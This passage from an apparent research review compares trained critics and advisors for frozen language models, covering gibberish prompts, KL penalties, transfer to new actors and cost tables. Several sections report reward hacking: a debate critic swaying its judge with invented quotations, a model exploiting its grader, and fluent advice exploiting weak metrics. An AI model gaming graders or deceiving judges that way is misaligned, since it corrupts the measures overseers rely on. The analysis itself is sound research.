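On seven classification tasks, the five-token gibberish prompts reached an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. When Deng and colleagues allowed only fluent prompts in a sentence-rewriting task, the score for preserving the sentence's meaning fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The gibberish prompts also kept much of their effect when used on other models.

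The task results really improved, so this wasn't reward hacking as defined here. Human raters also gave the rewritten sentences an average of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for sentences produced with human-written prompts. A critic that wrote effective gibberish would be acceptable to a user who only wants the task done. It would fail if people also needed the critique to explain what was wrong with the answer, but that is a separate goal, which the refinement reward doesn't measure.

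The KL penalty is a good defence against gibberish, because the warm-start model gives gibberish a very low probability. Suppose training has made a gibberish critique $e^{100}$ times more probable than it was after the warm start. With RL4F's initial coefficient for summaries, 0.01, the penalty is $0.01\times100=1$, which cancels the largest possible reward. With its coefficient for sorting, 0.00001, the penalty is only 0.001.

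The penalty is much less effective against fluent text. Advice to repeat the question is ordinary English, and might be only $e^5$ times more probable than before. The penalty would then be 0.05, much less than the 0.43 that this advice added to the reward in the shop example.

A KL penalty strong enough to stop such hacks can also stop useful learning. In coding experiments reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without the penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time when given its training prompt. A strong penalty suppressed this, but it also kept the model within 3 points of its accuracy before training.

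### Does a frozen actor limit the problem?

If Akyürek and colleagues are right that GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish, meaningless critiques are less likely to earn reward with a frozen actor like this. This is probably more true of current actors, which have been trained extensively to follow ordinary instructions. Critics also start out writing fluent text, and reinforcement learning can't reward gibberish that the critic never writes. RLPrompt's generator had no warm start on human prompts, so it was much more likely to find gibberish that worked.

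RLPrompt is nevertheless the main evidence against the conjecture, because its frozen models performed better with gibberish prompts than with fluent ones. Those models were small and had no training in following instructions, and RLPrompt didn't test GPT-3. Newer prompt generators are closer to critics. *PRL* (2025), for example, trains a language model that reasons before it writes a prompt for a frozen model. Its reward depends on the prompt's format and the frozen model's results, so it doesn't directly require the prompt to make sense to people.

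A more serious objection is that natural language can also mislead. In the debate experiments, the critic learned to sway the judge, a frozen language model, with fluent English that contained invented quotations. An actor that follows a false criticism will often produce a worse answer, and a sound checker will then give the critic no reward. But if the checker is a word-overlap score or a judge biased towards length, the actor can follow clear advice and earn an undeserved reward.

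A frozen model is also a fixed target for the model training against it. Wu and colleagues tested this by freezing RLAC's critic while the generator kept training. Within three rounds, the share of the critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because the generator had learned to avoid the errors this critic looked for. In biographies, the generator learned to write less, and the average number of facts fell from 31.7 to 21.5. Most of the lost facts were false, but about two were correct. When the critic kept training, the number of correct facts rose by two. When a critic trains against a frozen actor instead, the actor's weaknesses likewise stay the same throughout training.

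The conjecture is therefore plausible for gibberish, but it gives little reason to expect that critics will avoid readable advice that exploits a bad measure. One could test the claim about gibberish by training critics for a current actor with and without a warm start and a KL penalty, then asking people what the actor should do according to each critique. If people understood the critiques equally well in every case, the actor, rather than the warm start or the penalty, would probably be keeping them readable.

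## Does a trained critic help other actors, and is it worth its cost?

A trained critic is more useful if it also helps actors it never trained with, because companies often replace their models. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3 models that served as actors in RL4F and Retroformer, so a critic that helped only those models would now be useless.

### Critics with a new actor

Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor, then used it, without further training, to critique GPT-4o's programs. The table gives the percentage of correct programs after one round and after five.

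| Critic | CodeContests: 1 / 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench: 1 / 5 rounds | MBPP+: 1 / 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 / 19.52 | 35.36 / 35.54 | 76.67 / 76.08 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 / 20.61 | 34.82 / 35.18 | 77.41 / 76.61 |
| CTRL | 23.03 / 25.45 | 33.39 / 34.11 | 77.83 / 77.94 |

On CodeContests, the critic affected GPT-4o much as it had affected Qwen2.5-Coder, the actor it trained with. In one round, GPT-4o repaired 6% of its wrong programs and broke 12% of its right ones, compared with 5% and 11% for Qwen2.5-Coder. After five rounds, GPT-4o had gained 4.8 points, or eight of the 165 problems, having repaired 13 programs and broken five in an average run. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a single run would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The evidence is somewhat stronger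 than that because the result is an average over five runs.

The trained critic did worse than both untrained critics on LiveCodeBench. After one round, it trailed the untrained Qwen critic by 2 points, mainly because GPT-4o repaired only about half as many programs with its advice as with Qwen's. The published percentages imply a test set of 112 problems, so the gap is about two problems and could be due to chance. On MBPP+, the trained critic barely changed the result, while the other two made it slightly worse.

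Xie and colleagues conclude that relatively weak critics can guide stronger actors. Their results support this only on CodeContests, which is also the only benchmark where Qwen2.5-Coder is clearly weaker than GPT-4o. Its first attempts on CodeContests passed 7.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. On LiveCodeBench the two models were less than 2 points apart, and on MBPP+ they were level. The CodeContests result is still encouraging. A second attempt alone probably doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed when it tried again with advice from either of the two untrained critics.

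Retroformer's results with GPT-4 probably test transfer too, because Yao and colleagues name only GPT-3 as the actor when they describe the critic's training, and they give only one set of training reflections for each environment. With GPT-4 and four retries, Retroformer led Reflexion by 54% to 52% on HotPotQA and by 46% to 44% on WebShop. Each of these tests has 100 tasks, so both leads could easily be due to chance. Only the lead on AlfWorld, where Retroformer solved every task, is clear.

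How much an actor gains also depends on how well it can follow advice. Kim and colleagues gave the same critiques to smaller and larger actors on 1,000 writing tasks, and the larger ones followed the critiques more closely and improved their answers more. A critic might therefore help a strong new actor more than the actor it trained with. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, critics trained with other actors produced only 63% to 76% of the gain from the critic trained with the actor being tested.

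### Advisors for recent closed models

Before *RL4F*, *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023) tried to steer a closed model by training a small one to write a hint for each input, such as keywords that a summary should include. The small model first gets supervised training on hints picked out by simple rules or human annotators. The paper suggests that future hints could use a "machine language" that guides the large model better but makes less sense to people. Such a language might not work on other models, although RLPrompt's gibberish prompts kept much of their effect when Deng and colleagues tried them on new ones.

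*How to Train Your Advisor* uses GRPO to train small Qwen models as advisors, with no supervised stage and no limits on the form of the advice. In most tasks, the advisor reads only the task. For tax returns, it works as a critic, reading the actor's first attempt before the actor revises it. For fixing software, it reads the actor's latest actions and gives new advice every five actions.

The researchers trained each advisor with a cheap actor, then tested it with more capable actors. Each arrow points from the actor's result without advice to its result with advice.

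| Task | Measure | Actor used in training | New actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | Correct (%) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
| Translation | chrF | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Translation | chrF | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 40.2 → 45.1 |
| Fixing software | Steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |
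| Fixing software | Steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | GPT-5: 8.1 → 7.1 |

The tax result is the most relevant to critics, and the stronger actor gained more than the one used in training. But the test has only 25 taxpayers, all from the benchmark's easiest level, and GPT-5.2's gain amounts to four or five returns. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt, since the comparison doesn't include direct refinement. A second attempt doesn't always help, though. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% with an untrained advisor, so training the advisor made a large difference for that model.

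In the software task, the reward is 0 if the actor does not fix the problem and between 0.5 and 1 if it does, with more for fewer steps. With an untrained advisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash took fewer steps, but the share of problems it fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The trained advisor kept that share at 61.2% and saved almost as many steps. In one example, the advice before training was a long plan with a proposed fix, and after training it was a single command to search the code for the relevant word. The paper's abstract reports a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but the step counts in its introduction work out to 17%. The higher figure matches the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 49 test problems come from one software library, so it is unclear whether the advisor would help with other code.

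The translations are from Kalamang, a language with very little written text, and chrF measures how closely their spelling matches a reference translation. The advisor probably learned facts about Kalamang that GPT-4o mini lacked. GPT-5 seems to have had most of them already, since it scored 46.2 without advice, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. This would explain why the gain shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6.

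Other advisors had to learn people's preferences from rewards alone. One learned that a user called Matei wanted ten-word reviews. When that advisor switched from advising GPT-4o mini to advising Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it raised the reward for reviews of the right length from 0.43 to 0.84 out of 1. No actor, however capable, could have worked out Matei's preference from the request.

These results suggest that small advisors help strong actors mainly by supplying information the actors lack. A trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, where the actor needed no special information. CTRL's result on CodeContests is better evidence that a weaker model can find a stronger one's mistakes, but the stronger model in that test, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The newest actors in the advisor tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and both now have successors.

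The researchers also tried letting the actor decide when to ask for advice, which should have saved calls. The frontier models rarely asked, and the researchers could not train them to ask more often.

### Sampling more answers

A critique cycle uses three generations (a first answer, a critique and a refinement), so Xi and colleagues compared $K$ cycles with $3K$ independent answers, taking the most common final answer in each case. The $K$ cycles did better on MATH, which is good evidence that Critique-RL helps more than extra sampling would.

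The comparison still favours the critic in some ways. It counts generations, but the critic and the actor also read the earlier texts in each cycle, so a cycle takes more compute than three fresh answers of the same length. It also leaves out the compute used to train the critic and to train the actor to follow critiques. Users of a closed model can't train the actor to follow critiques, so their actor may benefit less.

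Drawing more samples helps much more when a checker is available at the time of use. On TheoremQA, Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right 19.4% of the time, and Critique-RL raised this to 21.4%. When the actor sampled ten answers without a critic, at least one was right on 39.8% of the questions. With a program that could recognise the right answer, ten samples would therefore raise accuracy far more than one critique. Without a checker, voting may fail to select the right answer, and it doesn't work for essays or other texts where every sample is different.

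### Using a stronger model as the critic

A large model can often criticise well without being trained to, which avoids the training cost. But when Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder as the actor, average accuracy over the three benchmarks after five rounds was higher with CTRL's trained critic (42.8%) than with GPT-4o as the critic (40.0%).

But anyone who can use GPT-4o as a critic can also have it write the programs. GPT-4o's first attempts averaged 43.5%, slightly more than Qwen2.5-Coder achieved after five rounds with CTRL. The trained critic is therefore most useful to someone who can't use a stronger model, or who wants to improve the strongest model available.

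Kim and colleagues also compared their trained 8B critic with an untrained 120B model. An actor that learned from the 8B critic's advice scored higher on all six measures of writing and research, but its lead on the quality of research reports was only 0.1 points out of 100. The 120B model also scored every refinement during training, so the method needs the large model during training, but not afterwards. In mathematics, the untrained 70B critic tested by Yu and colleagues did better than their trained 8B critic, so training doesn't always make up for a large difference in size.

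### Searching for a better prompt

Automatic prompt search improves the actor's standing instructions, so it adds no calls when the actor answers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one such search:

1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks.
2. Have a language model read the records of those attempts, with their scores and any error messages, and rewrite the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if it does no better.
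4. Test the surviving prompt on a larger validation set, then choose a prompt to modify next.

In step 4, the search chooses among prompts that score best on at least one validation task, so it doesn't keep revising a single prompt that is good on average but hard to improve.

On six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using 3,936 attempts per benchmark on average. Training the model's weights with GRPO used 24,000 attempts and reached 48.9. GRPO did better only on AIME 2025, where it scored 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. Most of GEPA's attempts were used for validation, so a smaller validation set could reduce the number needed.

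GEPA's prompts also transferred well. Those developed for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts GEPA developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself. Trained critics are therefore not unique in producing advice that transfers to a new actor.

*How to Train Your Advisor* compares its advisors with GEPA, allowing both methods the same number of rewards. GEPA did much worse, scoring 33.0 to the advisor's 45.8 in translation and 58.4% to the advisor's 76.8% on tax returns. The difference was also large for users' preferences. GEPA may have been at a disadvantage in those tasks because the only feedback was a score, and its search works best with text that explains a failure.

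A more basic limitation of a fixed prompt is that it gives every input the same instructions. In a test with 100 users, a prompt that listed each user's preferred review length raised the reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while a trained advisor raised it to 0.85. Prompt search is probably the better first choice when one set of rules covers the whole task, but an advisor is more promising when each input needs different advice.

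### Training the actor

If the actor's weights are available, training it directly seems to work better than training an advisor. In the translation task, training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Giving an untrained copy a trained 3B advisor raised the score to 39.0, or 70% of that gain. Both scores were still rising when training ended, so longer runs might have changed the gap. The directly trained model also needs no second model when it answers.

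An advisor's main advantage, apart from working with closed models, is that it leaves the actor's other abilities intact. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on unrelated mathematics problems didn't fall when advisors for two of the preference tasks were left switched on.

### What a fair budget includes

A fair comparison has to count three costs:

- training the critic, including its warm start and the computer time;
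- the actor's calls during training, and any calls to a judge model;
- the extra calls for every answer once the critic is in use.

The second cost varies widely. CTRL's training required about 1.2 million refinements, which was practical because Xie and colleagues could run the open actor themselves. *How to Train Your Advisor* gives a much smaller example of 32,000 calls, based on 200 tasks, 20 passes over them and eight pieces of advice per task in each pass. The researchers estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheaper ones.

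The budget below uses the same 32,000 calls and assumes that a prompt search needs 4,000 calls to a frontier actor. It uses illustrative prices of $0.10 for a call to the frontier actor, $0.002 for a call to a cheap actor, $0.01 for a critique from a small model and $1,000 for the computer time for training. It ignores the cost of warm-start data and longer prompts.

| Method | One-time cost | Cost per answer | Total for 1,000 answers | Total for 100,000 answers |
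|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | $0 | $0.10 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Prompt search | $400 | $0.10 | $500 | $10,400 |
| Advice before the attempt, advisor trained with cheap actor | $1,064 | $0.11 | $1,174 | $12,064 |
| Direct refinement | $0 | $0.20 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Critic trained with cheap actor | $1,064 | $0.21 | $1,274 | $22,064 |
| Critic trained with frontier actor | $4,200 | $0.21 | $4,410 | $25,200 |
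| Vote among three answers | $0 | $0.30 | $300 | $30,000 |

For 1,000 answers, the critic costs at least four times as much as voting. Voting becomes more expensive than the critic after about 12,000 answers if the critic was trained with a cheap actor, and after about 47,000 if it was trained with the frontier actor. At 100,000 answers, most of the critic's added cost over a single attempt comes from the actor's second attempt rather than from training.

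Direct refinement is always cheaper than a critic, so a critic is worth its cost only if it improves the answers enough. Suppose the critic trained with a cheap actor raises accuracy by 1 percentage point over direct refinement. Over 100,000 answers, it provides 1,000 more correct answers for an extra $2,064, or about $2 each. Over 1,000 answers, it provides only ten more for an extra $1,074, or about $107 each. A critic that is no better than direct refinement isn't worth training at any volume, and RL4F's critic was barely better on sorting.

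Having the actor revise only the answers that the critic rejects, as in RefCritic, lowers the cost per answer. If the critic rejected 30% of answers, the average cost would be $0.14 instead of $0.21. Giving advice before the first attempt costs even less, but the advisor then can't respond to the actor's mistakes.

Transfer also makes a critic cheaper. A critic that can train with a cheap actor saves $3,136 in this example, and one that still works when the company replaces its actor doesn't need retraining. A critic that works on new tasks spreads its training cost over more answers. Xi and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, using two question sets that weren't in the critic's training. On SVAMP, which has simple word problems, Critique-RL raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 83.0% for the supervised critic. On the harder TheoremQA, it reached 21.4%, only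 0.9 points above the supervised critic.
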